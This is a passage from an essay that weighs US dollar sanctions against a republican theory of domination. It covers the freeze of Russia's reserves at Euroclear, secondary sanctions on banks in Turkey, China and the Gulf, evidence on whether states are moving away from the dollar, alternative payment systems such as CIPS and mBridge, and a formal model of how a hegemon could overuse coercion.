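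### Rules that answer to Americans

A defender can fairly say that OFAC looks nothing like a master acting on a whim. Executive orders state which conduct is penalized, OFAC publishes its lists, and a company that wants to comply can usually find out how. OFAC gave businesses time to wind down their dealings even during a war. Targets can petition and sue, and the Supreme Court has just struck down a president's central economic policy under IEEPA. If a power need only meet Guajardo's procedural standard, much of OFAC's daily work passes, far more easily than the naval blockade does.

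However, the rules mostly constrain how OFAC acts and leave the choice of target open. The president and the Treasury chose to target the sale of plane tickets in Kazakhstan and a ruling on a warrant in The Hague, neither of which the statute named as an offence. They acted under terms such as "significant transaction" and "unusual and extraordinary threat" that would fit almost anything.

Publishing the rules does not give the targets any control over them either. A boss who posts a list of opinions that will get an employee fired becomes more predictable, and the employee may be grateful for the warning, but the boss still decides what goes on the list. Clear rules can even strengthen what Pettit's earlier article calls intimidation, because a foreign airport then knows exactly which aircraft not to refuel.

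Foreigners have some recourse. FBME argued its case in court, and OFAC does correct mistakes. These remedies help a company that can show it did not do what OFAC says it did. But if Tour Invest did sell Mahan's tickets, and Kazakh law allowed it, the American procedure gives the company no way to argue that the decision should have been Kazakhstan's.

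## Sanctions imposed with allies: Russia since 2022

Neither Tour Invest nor the Kazakh government had any say in the American decision to punish the company. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States needed its allies, because they held most of the Russian money it wanted to freeze. By Pettit's test, a power is less arbitrary when a government needs its partners' agreement to use it, because the partners act as a check. It is less clear who benefits. An employee whose two bosses must agree before firing anyone is safer from either boss's bad moods, but still has to please both.

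### What Washington could not do alone

On 26 February the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission announced that they would stop the Russian central bank from using its foreign reserves and remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. Two days later the US and the EU banned transactions with the central bank, and other countries, including Japan, took similar steps. Russia lost the use of about 300 billion dollars, roughly half its reserves.

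A central bank keeps reserves, mostly foreign bonds and deposits, to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. These assets exist as entries in the books of foreign institutions, so a government can freeze them just by forbidding those institutions to carry out the central bank's instructions.

Russia had prepared for American sanctions. Its central bank sold most of its US government bonds in 2018, and by January 2022 it held only about 11 percent of its reserves in dollars and 34 percent in euros. Its reserves totaled some 630 billion dollars, so the United States could probably have frozen at most about 70 billion through its control of the dollar. Moving into euros would have protected much of the rest if the EU had not joined the sanctions.

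Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels that holds bonds for banks, funds and governments and collects what the issuers pay. When one of Russia's bonds matures, Euroclear receives the cash but may not pass it on, so the cash piles up on its balance sheet. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) show 202 billion euros of sanctioned Russian assets on a balance sheet of 241 billion. Euroclear earned 2.3 billion euros in interest on those assets in those six months and set aside 1.5 billion for the EU, which uses such payments to support Ukraine.

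Washington might have been able to coerce Euroclear, as it coerced SWIFT in 2018, because Euroclear also handles dollar securities. But threatening an institution that holds so much of Europe's debt would have been reckless, so in practice Washington needed the consent of European governments, which were willing to freeze the money anyway.

The EU also decided which banks to remove from SWIFT. A regulation of 1 March cut off seven, including VTB, Russia's second largest. It left out Sberbank, the largest, and Gazprombank, because Europeans paid for Russian oil and gas through them. The EU cut off Sberbank and two others in June, but not Gazprombank. European governments thus used their share of control to protect their own energy supply.

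### Who decides about the frozen reserves

EU sanctions normally lapse unless all 27 governments renew them every six months, so at first each government had a veto over the freeze. In 2024, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to lend Ukraine 50 billion dollars and repay the loans from the profits on the frozen assets. American officials wanted the EU to renew the freeze for longer periods so that the profits could not suddenly stop. Hungary held up this change, and the United States eventually lent its 20 billion dollar share without it.

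By late 2025 the allies disagreed about what to do with Russia's frozen reserves. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) describes a 28-point American peace plan, allegedly drafted with considerable Russian input. The plan would have put some of the frozen money into US-led reconstruction in Ukraine, with half the profits going to the United States, and some into a joint US-Russian investment vehicle. Europe would have contributed another $100 billion of its own. Under the rule that EU governments had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, any one of them could have released the reserves by refusing.

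On 12 December 2025 the EU closed that route by using Article 122 of its treaty, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority (normally 55 percent of the member states with 65 percent of the population). The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets. The ban has no fixed expiry date and is to end when Russia stops the war, pays Ukraine enough for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Even then, the Commission has to propose ending it and the governments have to vote. NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025) noted that the ban was a blow to the Kremlin's hope of getting the money back through the American plan.

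The EU strengthened its position against Washington with a regulation that took the veto away from its own members. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called it unlawful. Belgium agreed to it, but reportedly joined Italy, Bulgaria and Malta in a statement that it should not set a precedent. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the regulation is really foreign policy and exceeds the EU's powers. The regulation's case for an economic emergency is rather indirect, since it depends on Russia spending the money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, and so damaging the European economy.

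A week later EU leaders considered using the money. Under the Commission's proposed "reparations loan", the EU would have used the cash at Euroclear to fund a loan to Ukraine, which Ukraine would have repaid only if Russia paid reparations. Germany pushed hard for this. Belgium feared that Russia would sue and that the other member states would not share the cost. Belgian resistance was the main reason the plan failed, according to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025). The leaders agreed instead that the EU would borrow 90 billion euros on the markets and lend it to Ukraine. They kept the Russian assets frozen and reserved the right to use them to repay the loan.

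The 90 billion was not expected to be enough, and in August 2026 Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain asked the Commission to look for new ways to use the assets. Euractiv's *Belgien lehnt den Einsatz russischer Vermögenswerte für die Ukraine entschieden ab* reports that Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, rejected the request on television. The Commission resumed work in September anyway, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). One idea was to move the assets to a separate EU body, which might relieve Belgium of the legal risk.

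On 21 October the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, told parliament he was certain the Commission would not propose any new operation with the assets. He said that after he warned fellow leaders about the legal consequences of their language, one said it was "as if I had gone over that debate with a flamethrower", according to The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026). De Wever has an interest in declaring the matter closed, and he admitted that other governments might try again.

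Belgium, a country of 12 million people, has therefore stopped Germany and the European Commission from spending Russia's reserves, which is a clear check by one ally on others. The check incidentally protects Russia, but Russia cannot invoke it and would lose that protection as soon as somebody found a guarantee that satisfied Belgium.

Russia has limited recourse under European law. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the central bank in its claim against Euroclear, and in July another rejected Euroclear's appeal, but the EU regulation forbids anyone in the EU to enforce such judgments. It does allow a court to review whether the freeze is legal. The central bank had gone to court in Luxembourg by early March, and in September it challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering 200 billion euros, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges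 EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). The judges belong to the side that froze its money, though the same courts ruled for Kadi against their own governments. The European freeze is somewhat less arbitrary than most OFAC actions because it has stated conditions for release and is subject to court review.

### Banks in Turkey, China and the Gulf

Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates did not join the sanctions, and in 2022 and 2023 their companies sold Russia much of what Western firms had stopped selling it. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened banks in these countries with secondary sanctions. It lets the Treasury restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States, or freeze its assets there, if the bank handles a significant transaction involving Russia's military-industrial base, even if the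 bank did not know about the connection.

In June 2024 the US Treasury widened its definition of Russia's "military-industrial base" to include everyone it had blocked under its main Russia sanctions order, including Sberbank and VTB. The change did not require any European government's agreement, and it meant that a Turkish bank that accepted a payment from Sberbank for a shipment of furniture could, in principle, lose its dollar accounts.

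Trade suffered well before the Treasury punished anybody:

- **Turkey:** exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier.
- **China:** exports to Russia had grown by 47 percent in 2023, but in March 2024 they were about 16 percent lower than in March 2023.
- **The Gulf:** Reuters reported in March 2024 that two large Emirati banks had suspended some accounts linked to trade in Russian goods. Russian oil companies were waiting up to several months for payments through banks in the UAE, Turkey and China.

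The order probably does not explain all of this. Both countries' exports had been unusually strong in early 2023, and American and European officials were separately pressing Turkey to stop re-exporting goods with military uses. The effect on China did not last. Its exports to Russia rose by about 4 percent over the whole of 2024, as traders turned to paid intermediaries and to small regional banks with no dollar business to lose. The order seems mainly to have made trade with Russia slower and more expensive.

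Europe's participation made it harder for these outsiders to use the euro to avoid American sanctions. In 2018 a firm trading with Iran could hope to be paid in euros, because European law supported such trade. After 2022 a Turkish firm trading with Russia faced European banks that were enforcing Europe's own sanctions. In Lovett's terms, sharing control made the power less arbitrary for the countries that shared it. But it also made everyone else more dependent, because the issuers of the two main reserve currencies were now acting together.

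### Rosneft and Lukoil

On 22 October 2025 OFAC listed Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which together accounted for about half of its crude exports. The Trump administration wanted to push Moscow towards a ceasefire. The United Kingdom had listed both companies a week earlier, and the EU tightened its ban on dealing with Rosneft the next day. But the EU had no such ban on Lukoil, which owned refineries and petrol stations in several member states.

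Chinese state oil companies quickly suspended purchases of Russian oil delivered by sea. Reliance, an Indian company that had been a leading buyer, stopped importing Russian crude for the refinery that makes its fuel for export. It also had another reason to stop, because the EU was about to ban fuel made from Russian crude. India's imports of Russian oil fell by roughly a third between November and December. That drop overstates the effect of the sanctions, since refiners had rushed to buy before the American deadline of 21 November.

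The sanctions also hit America's allies. Germany had taken control of Rosneft's German refineries in 2022, but Rosneft still owned the shares, so the business counted as blocked under OFAC's 50 percent rule. The German government had to ask the United States for an assurance that banks and suppliers could keep dealing with the business, and OFAC issued a six-month licence. Bulgaria also needed a licence because Lukoil owned its only large refinery. President Trump gave Hungary a one-year exemption for Russian energy after Orbán visited the White House.

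Lukoil tried to sell its foreign business. Gunvor, a trading company based in Switzerland, made an offer but withdrew it in November 2025, after the US Treasury called Gunvor "the Kremlin's puppet" and said it would never get a licence. In January 2026 Lukoil announced a deal with the American investment firm Carlyle that also needed US approval.

OFAC's licence to negotiate a sale was originally due to expire that month. OFAC extended it to 19 September (BlackSeaNews, *Минфин США продлил лицензию на продажу зарубежных активов Лукойла до 19 сентября*), and in October added another month, to 21 November (RT, *Минфин США продлил до 21 ноября лицензию на продажу зарубежных активов ЛУКОЙЛа*, 2026). It also extended two licences for other dealings with Lukoil's international holding company and related entities (Lester and O'Kane, *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*, 2026).

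Lukoil's European business has thus depended on permissions that Washington can decline to renew. Germany shared control over the Russian assets held at Euroclear, but it had to ask Washington for permission when its own refineries were at stake. That put it in much the same position as a Turkish bank, though with better access to the White House. A government can therefore be an ally on one measure and an outsider on another in the same week.

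### Has Russia any complaint?

Some will say that Russia, at least, has no grounds for complaint, because it was trying to dominate Ukraine by force and the sanctions were a way of resisting. It would be perverse for someone who values freedom from domination to object to that.

This is a good argument for the sanctions as acts of interference, but it doesn't settle whether the coalition dominates Russia. Gädeke (2016) argues in *The Domination of States* that good reasons for a particular act of interference do not justify a standing power to interfere arbitrarily. Suppose a judge sends a burglar to prison for a year, and a neighbour locks an equally guilty burglar in a cellar for a year. The judge and the neighbour may both have good reasons, but only the burglar in prison can appeal.

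The coalition is somewhere between the judge and the neighbour. Russia can get a hearing under European law, but in its opponents' courts. The UN Security Council would be the natural judge between them, but Russia has a veto there and used it to block a resolution on the invasion. This weakens any Russian complaint about the lack of such a judge.

However, the argument applies only to the aggressor. A Turkish furniture exporter who cannot get paid was not dominating Ukraine. All trade with Russia helps finance the war to some degree, furniture much less than machine parts, but the exporter had no chance to make that distinction to anyone who could act on it.

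### Pettit and Gädeke on unrepresentative states

Pettit's theory provides another argument that Russia has no complaint. As Gädeke reconstructs it, only a representative state, one that its people effectively control, has a claim against domination by outsiders. Pettit may extend this to undemocratic states that do not oppress their people. But he thinks it would be "madness" to treat an oppressive state's freedom from outside domination as an ideal, since it could license mass murder. By 2022 the Russian government had jailed, exiled or banned most of its serious opponents, so it almost certainly fails the test. Gädeke notes that the same reasoning applies to states that dominate people abroad.

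Pettit nonetheless holds that every people has a claim against domination, however its state is organised. Gädeke replies that he cannot separate the people from the state in this way, because dominating any state also dominates its people. Suppose a powerful neighbour dominates a small dictatorship. Rebels overthrow the dictator and want to build a free state, but they can do so only in ways the neighbour allows. Both before and after the revolution, the people lack what Gädeke calls constitutive power, the power to make the state their own.

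The frozen reserves fit the example fairly well. If Russians replaced their government with a democratic one, it would inherit the freeze and have to meet the EU's conditions before it could use the money. Part of that burden would not be domination, because a state's debts survive a change of regime and the new government would still owe Ukraine reparations. But the EU would decide how much compensation was enough and whether Russia still posed a risk, and Russian voters would have no control over either decision beyond what they could win in a European court.

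Gädeke also points out that a politically oppressive state may still act for its citizens in economic matters, for instance by protecting monetary stability against powerful outsiders. Central bank reserves serve this purpose. When the coalition froze Russia's reserves, the rouble plunged and the central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5 to 20 percent. This made borrowing more expensive for anyone in Russia who needed a loan, including people who opposed the war.

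Pettit can accept all this and answer that the harm is justified if it reduces worse domination elsewhere. Gädeke's strongest reply is that if the powerful party alone decides that its domination of another state does more good than harm, it is already dominating that state, whatever its reasons. Only shared institutions that do not themselves dominate could give anyone the authority to interfere.

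Gädeke seems right about the coalition's relation to Russia, and the point applies even more to Washington's power over Turkey or the UAE. But the standard is hard to act on. No shared institution could have authorised sanctions on a permanent member of the Security Council, so a government that waited for such authorisation in February 2022 would have left Ukraine with less help. Perhaps the best position is that the freeze was justified but the power behind it still needs checks that Russians and others can use.

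### What allies can check

Europe could refuse or reshape a measure when it controlled the institution that had to carry it out, as with Euroclear and SWIFT. When a measure worked through American banks, as with Executive Order 14114 and the oil companies, European governments could only ask for exceptions. Even when consulted, an ally is a reliable check only if it holds something that the leading power needs and cannot easily replace.

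Allies also use their power to check sanctions for their own purposes. European governments kept Gazprombank connected because they wanted gas, and Belgium protected Russia's money because it feared a lawsuit. Outsiders benefit only when their interests match an ally's. Adding members to the coalition would give more governments a say but leave the remaining outsiders with fewer places to bank.

Even a check of this kind may fail under pressure. Kreilinger notes that the EU failed to fight back against President Trump's tariffs despite being a powerful trade bloc, and asks whether it would hold on to the Russian assets if Washington and Moscow both demanded their release. Under the December 2025 regulation, the two governments would have to win over a majority of EU governments instead of one, and the Commission would have to propose the release.

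## Do states accept dollar power or only put up with it?

Governments stay in the dollar system for very different reasons, and some stay while preparing to leave. Germany willingly joined the freeze on Russia's reserves, but it also had to ask Washington for a licence to keep refineries on its own soil running. Under the argument from dollar power, Germany would count as having "tolerated" American power in both cases, because it stayed in the dollar system throughout.

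### Four attitudes

A government endorses dollar power if it would keep the arrangement even if it could leave without loss. It accepts a bargain if it dislikes Washington's power to exclude it but thinks the benefits, such as help in a crisis, are worth the risk. It acquiesces if it wants to escape that power but leaving would do it too much harm. Or it may be quietly preparing to leave by investing in an alternative it does not yet need.

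All four governments use dollars, so we can't tell them apart by the volume of their dollar business. Their responses to changing circumstances reveal more. A government that endorses the arrangement should defend it even when nobody is threatening it, and turn down workable alternatives. One that has accepted a bargain should cooperate more when Washington consults it and less when Washington breaks the terms. An acquiescent government complies under protest, and stops complying wherever Washington can't see or punish it. A government preparing for exclusion spends money in ways that would otherwise make little commercial sense, such as buying gold that earns no interest or building a payment system that few customers have asked for.

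Many governments probably put up with dollar power while preparing alternatives to it. Most users of dollars are firms, not governments. An importer in Istanbul that pays in dollars because its supplier buys steel in them is not expressing a view about OFAC.

### What dollar users get

A common currency makes other currencies easier to exchange. Thirty currencies make 435 possible pairs, most of which would have few buyers and sellers. If everyone trades through the dollar, 29 markets are enough, and each is larger and cheaper to use.

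The dollar also tends to hold its value in a crisis. In the interview *Matteo Maggiori on Geoeconomic Power* (Singh, 2026), the Stanford economist points out that the dollar rose sharply in October 2008, although the banking crisis was centred on the United States. Many governments would have stopped foreigners from taking their money out, but Washington did not. Investors value this safety enough to accept annual returns on dollar assets that are between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points lower.

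Private use of the dollar has held up through two decades of growing sanctions. Evans, Davies and Farrell report in *Coercion and currency de-risking as drivers of economic disorder* that the dollar's share of trade invoicing stayed above half from 2015 to 2025. Firms evidently think the currency is worth its risks. That supports the defender's claim that the dollar system does a lot of good, but users can value the dollar and still object to the US government's power to cut them off from it.

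The best evidence of a bargain is the Federal Reserve's swap lines, because through them the United States gives other governments something they badly need. Banks in Seoul or Frankfurt borrow dollars for short periods to fund longer loans. In a panic their lenders stop lending, and their own central bank cannot print dollars. Under a swap line, the Federal Reserve sells dollars to the foreign central bank in exchange for that bank's currency, and the foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks. The two central banks agree to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate, with interest.

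The Federal Reserve opened dollar swap lines to 14 central banks in the crisis that began in 2007, and they were using about 580 billion dollars at the peak in December 2008. In 2013 it made its lines with the eurozone, Japan, Britain, Canada and Switzerland permanent. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, it offered temporary lines to the other nine: Australia, Brazil, Denmark, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden. Nearly all the recipients are American allies or close partners with large financial centres. Turkey sought a line in 2020 and did not get one. No African central bank received one in either crisis. Central banks without a line can borrow dollars overnight from the Federal Reserve, but only against US government bonds they already own.

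The Federal Reserve's swap lines also protect American markets, so they are not simply a favour, but no country has a right to one. Reuters reported in March 2025 that some European officials were asking whether they could still count on the Federal Reserve in a crisis. That October, the US Treasury gave Argentina a separate 20 billion dollar swap line, and President Trump suggested that American generosity would depend on whether President Milei's party won the coming election. Swap lines are therefore both a benefit of the dollar system and another thing Washington can withhold.

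### Do sanctions drive governments away?

In 2016 Jack Lew, President Obama's Treasury Secretary, warned that the more the United States used financial sanctions, the more it would encourage others to look for alternatives to the dollar. The speech led McDowell to write *Bucking the Buck* (2023), the fullest attempt to find out whether Lew was right.

McDowell distinguishes anti-dollar policies, which are whatever a government does to reduce its dependence on the dollar, from actual de-dollarisation. In the Mercatus Center interview *Dan McDowell on Bucking the Buck*, he explains that these policies often don't lead to de-dollarisation. Venezuela, for example, launched an oil-backed cryptocurrency as an anti-dollar policy, but hardly anyone used it.

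McDowell measured sanctions by counting the executive orders behind them. These rose from 20 in 2000, aimed at four countries, to about 90 in 2020, aimed at 21, or roughly one country in ten. McDowell's *The Anti-Dollar Gold Rush* (2023), a chapter of the book, finds that gold reserves grew faster in countries that were sanctioned or at high risk of sanctions than in the rest. He also found a link between sanctions and falling foreign holdings of US Treasury bonds. Niazi's review *Bucking the Buck* (2024) reports that sanctioned and at-risk states were more likely to move their trade out of dollars, and that sanctioned states were more likely to sign currency swap agreements with other central banks.

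After the United States imposed its harshest sanctions to date on Russian companies in April 2018, the dollar's share of Russia's reserves fell from about 45 percent to 20 percent within the year. The share of Russian exports to China paid for in dollars fell from about 80 percent to 30 percent. Turkey, a NATO member that faced much milder sanctions and threats, bought around 300 tonnes of gold between 2017 and 2020 but had little success in moving its trade out of dollars.

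Norrlöf (2024), in *Daniel McDowell*, doubts the statistics. The sanctions measure is meant to capture pressure on governments, but the bond data also include private holders. The bond model uses a smooth time trend, where Norrlöf would control for each year separately, and it leaves out influences such as interest rates and trade with the United States. The gold model omits financial crises, which could matter because sanctions spread quickly after 2008, when central banks everywhere had new reasons to want gold.

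These are fair criticisms, and McDowell's estimates may well be too high. But a global crisis would not explain why Russia changed its reserves so abruptly in 2018, or why Turkey began buying gold when it did. *Reserves, Sanctions and Tariffs in a Time of Uncertainty*, an independent study that takes account of military alliances and voting at the UN, also finds that financial sanctions have a significant effect on central banks' dollar holdings. Lew seems to have been right that sanctions push governments away from the dollar, at least those with reason to think they might be sanctioned next.

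McDowell has never predicted the end of dollar dominance. In *Geoeconomics will loom large in reserve manager decisions* (2023), written for OMFIF, a London think tank on central banking, he expects US bonds to remain the core of most central banks' portfolios. He describes US adversaries hedging at the margin, as states would if they were preparing to leave the dollar but leaving was still too expensive.

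### Reserves and gold

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the currency shares of the world's foreign exchange reserves every quarter. The dollar's share fell from 57.18 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 56.70 percent in the second, when reserves totaled 13.22 trillion dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). The euro's share rose to 20.6 percent, its highest since 2014, according to ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026).

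The decline in the dollar's share of foreign exchange reserves is weak evidence that states are rejecting American power. The share fell from 71 percent in 1999 to about 62 percent by 2010, before most of the sanctions that McDowell counted. It also rose slightly in the first quarter of 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran.

Small changes in the dollar's share of reserves often don't result from anyone's decisions. Suppose a central bank holds 57 billion dollars in US bonds and the equivalent of 43 billion in other currencies. If those currencies rise by 5 percent against the dollar, they are worth 45.15 billion, and the dollar's share drops from 57 to 55.8 percent although the bank has sold nothing. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025) found in *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* that exchange rates caused nearly all of the fall in the second quarter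 of 2025.

The figures can also understate the shift because they leave out gold. Central banks were net sellers of gold until about 2010 and have bought heavily since. In 2022, the year Russia's reserves were frozen, they bought more than in any other year on record. Gold pays no interest and is far harder to sell than a Treasury bond, but foreign governments cannot freeze gold that a central bank keeps in its own vault.

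Surveys in 2026 suggest that this is no longer only a habit of sanctioned states:

- For the first time, more central banks and public funds planned to cut their dollar holdings over the next decade than to raise them, in a survey of 90 institutions reported by Mann (2026), in *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*.
- Only 5 percent of reserve managers were thinking of adding dollars, against 16 percent for euros and 32 percent for gold, according to La Tribune's *Les banques centrales accélèrent leur diversification du dollar vers l’or et l’euro* (2026).
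- Of 76 central banks that answered a World Gold Council survey, 74 percent expected the dollar's share of reserves to be lower in five years. The council promotes gold, and an expectation about others is not a plan.

Some of this is ordinary caution about American debt and policy. A central bank that fears a weaker dollar would buy gold even if the United States imposed no sanctions. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that reserve managers want to reduce their dollar holdings than that they fear American power.

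France shows how hard motives are to read. Between July 2025 and January 2026 it removed its remaining 129 tonnes of gold from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by selling the old bars and buying new ones to store in Paris. *'Different from anything in the past 80 years of dollar dominance'* (Rogelberg, 2026) sets this beside Canada's new sovereign wealth fund and quotes a broker's analyst who sees allies backing away from a weaponised dollar. The Canadian fund is meant to build infrastructure at home and make the economy less dependent on the United States, which has little to do with who clears Canada's payments. The governor of the Bank of France denied any political motive, and the old bars did need upgrading, but France could have kept the new ones in New York.

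In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue that official reserves are the wrong number to watch because governments have moved their dollars elsewhere rather than sold them. China's state banks report 3.3 trillion dollars in foreign assets, almost as much as its central bank holds. About 70 percent of the commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55 percent of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which it disclosed the figure. Korea's public pension fund now has more foreign assets than its central bank has reserves.

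If they are right, China is less prepared to leave the dollar than its official reserves suggest, because Washington can freeze a state bank's dollars as well as a central bank's. China has moved some of its US bonds to custodians outside the United States, probably including some in Belgium. That looks like weaker protection than it once did, because most of Russia's frozen money is held in Belgium.

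### Payment systems outside New York

Gold protects savings, but a country that wants to trade without Washington's permission needs another way to pay. China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015. It settles yuan payments between banks under Chinese jurisdiction, roughly as CHIPS settles dollar payments under American jurisdiction.

CIPS handled 180 trillion yuan (about 25 trillion dollars) in 2025, and by July 2026 it had more than 200 direct members and over 1,600 banks that connected through them, according to Harrison (2026), in *America’s Sanctions Are Building a Post-Dollar World*. CHIPS handles some 1.8 trillion dollars a day, so it processes the same amount in about 14 working days. CIPS also relies on SWIFT, the network it might one day have to replace, because many of its indirect members use SWIFT to send their instructions.

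The mBridge project is smaller but would break more completely with the existing payment system. The central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates developed it with the BIS, and Saudi Arabia's central bank joined in 2024. Each central bank can issue a digital version of its currency on a shared ledger. A bank in Dubai can pay a bank in Bangkok within seconds, without a correspondent account, a SWIFT message or a New York bank that can see the payee's name. This would remove both the chokepoint and the panopticon. The BIS left in October 2024. Its general manager denied that politics was the reason, though Russia had been promoting a similar system for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

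By late November 2025 mBridge had carried about 4,000 payments worth some 55 billion dollars in total, about a thirtieth of what CHIPS handles in one day. Around 95 percent of the value was in digital yuan, so mBridge is so far mainly a new way to use China's currency. A user who fears being cut off by Washington would have to trust Beijing instead.

Europe's projects instead target American card networks, which handle most card payments in the eurozone. Many eurozone countries have no national card scheme. The digital euro would be electronic cash issued by the European Central Bank. In late 2025, the bank planned to pilot it in 2027 and first issue it in 2029, provided that EU legislators passed the necessary law. A group of European banks already runs Wero, a payment app that moves money directly between bank accounts.

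Either one could help Nicolas Guillou, the sanctioned judge in The Hague, pay for dinner without an American company's consent, but neither would have saved INSTEX, which depended on European banks that would not risk their dollar accounts. McDowell says in the International Risk Podcast's *The Dollar, Sanctions, and the Limits of Monetary Power* that most central banks' digital currencies are for shoppers at home and that the cross-border experiments remain small.

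Still, these projects are good evidence of how governments regard dollar power. European shoppers can already pay by card, so convenience alone hardly explains why governments put so much effort into them. Maggiori observes that governments in Europe and elsewhere want to supplement the dollar rather than replace it, with an alternative for perhaps 10 or 20 percent of their payments that they could expand quickly if they had to.

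### Why shares and power can move separately

A central bank could sell half its US bonds without making the Istanbul importer any safer from US sanctions, because the importer's bank would still need its correspondent account in New York. Holding gold helps only partly, because a country that wants to buy wheat with it must usually first sell it for a currency the wheat seller will take, most often the dollar. The dollar's share of reserves can therefore fall for decades while Washington's power to exclude others from dollar payments stays much the same.

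Alexander Evans, in the volume with Davies and Farrell, describes a possible "hollow dollar" that remains the world's leading currency while more and more payments go through systems that Washington does not control. Sanctions might then lose much of their force before the reserve figures changed dramatically.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why a small alternative could matter so much. A firm that loses an input has to make do with substitutes, and the damage depends on how large a share of its spending, s, went on the lost input. It also depends on how easily one input can stand in for another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. In the kind of production function they use, losing the input multiplies the firm's costs for that whole group of inputs by

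(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

The first ten percentage points of payment spending that a bank moves from American services to an alternative protect it far more than later ones. With an illustrative elasticity of 3, a bank that relied on American services for 95 percent of that spending would see its payment costs rise to about 4.5 times their previous level if Washington cut it off. At 85 percent, they would rise to about 2.6 times. Going from 60 percent to 50 would only lower the multiple from about 1.6 to 1.4.

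Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its partners supply more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that many countries buy abroad. Maggiori concludes that it would be a mistake to dismiss a rise in China's share of international currency use from 3 percent to 10. Ten percent of the world's business would be enough to sustain a country the size of Russia or Brazil under sanctions.

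That is true only if China lets the country in. Although China was friendly with Venezuela, it was reluctant to keep up non-dollar payments. An alternative run by another great power reduces dependence on the United States most for countries that can play the two powers off against each other.

### Does overuse limit the hegemon?

If coercion drives users away, the United States has a selfish reason to hold back. Clayton and colleagues set out this argument in a formal model, in which a hegemon runs a global payment service that works better the more countries use it. Every other country can also run a home system that only its own banks use. Governments first decide how far to tax, subsidise or ban each system. The hegemon then demands money or political favours from foreign banks and threatens to cut off any that refuse.

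Call the value of a bank's business V(in) if it has access to the hegemon's service and V(out) if it does not, and call the cost of meeting the demand T. The bank will comply as long as

V(in) − T ≥ V(out)

so the most that the hegemon can demand is V(in) minus V(out).

Suppose the bank's business is worth 100 with access to the global payment system and 60 without it. The hegemon demands 40, which leaves the bank no better off than it would be without access. The bank's government anticipates this. It gains nothing from letting the bank use the global system, and the home system becomes smaller and worse as payments move abroad. If the government bans the global system, the home system might improve until the bank's business is worth 70. When every government reasons this way, the hegemon gets nothing, and the world loses a payment system that would have been better for everyone.

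If the hegemon can bind itself to take no more than a tenth of V(in), the bank keeps 90, its government has no reason for a ban, and the hegemon collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the IMF and the World Trade Organization can be seen partly as promises of this kind. In practice, Maggiori argues, Washington should make clear that it will not disconnect anyone from the payment system over anything less serious than, say, the invasion of a peaceful neighbour.

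No government has banned its banks from using dollars altogether, and Clayton and colleagues call their result stark. Domestic alternatives are poor and take years to build, the dollar's benefits are large, and Washington's demands are rarely heavy enough to outweigh those benefits. The model is more persuasive about the direction of policy than about how far governments will go. It predicts the partial, costly hedging that McDowell documented, and it explains why hedging by one country can encourage others to hedge, since each departure makes the global system a little less useful.

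The model also assumes that the hegemon thinks ahead. The damage from overusing sanctions comes slowly and falls on later governments, while a president who imposes them gets the credit at once. Lew warned about overuse in 2016, and his successors have used sanctions more.

The threat of users leaving the dollar is a weak check on domination. It depends on what many countries do over many years, so no single bank or government can use it. It protects Tour Invest, the Kazakh ticket agent, least, because the firm's treatment will not change anyone's choice of currency. In the model, the promise of restraint makes other countries richer but also makes the hegemon more powerful, so by Pettit's test it would reduce domination only if somebody outside Washington could enforce it.

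### Allies, adversaries and the countries in between

The allies' behaviour best fits a bargain. In 2018, when Washington forced European companies out of Iran, the French finance minister, the German foreign minister and the president of the European Commission all called for more independence from the dollar. McDowell thinks this talk cooled after 2022 because the Biden administration had consulted the Europeans and accommodated their need for Russian energy. It has since revived amid tariffs and doubts about swap lines. The allies' support rises and falls with Washington's behaviour, as one would expect if they saw dollar power as a bargain that Washington may be breaking, rather than something they endorsed. Europe's payment projects are early preparation for doing without American card networks, but not yet for doing without dollars.

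Adversaries put up with dollar power where they have no choice, while preparing for sanctions as best they can. Russia had been preparing openly since 2018. China is doing so more quietly, and the trillions of dollars in its state banks make the scale hard to judge. Iran is so completely shut out of the dollar system that it makes little sense to ask whether it tolerates the arrangement.

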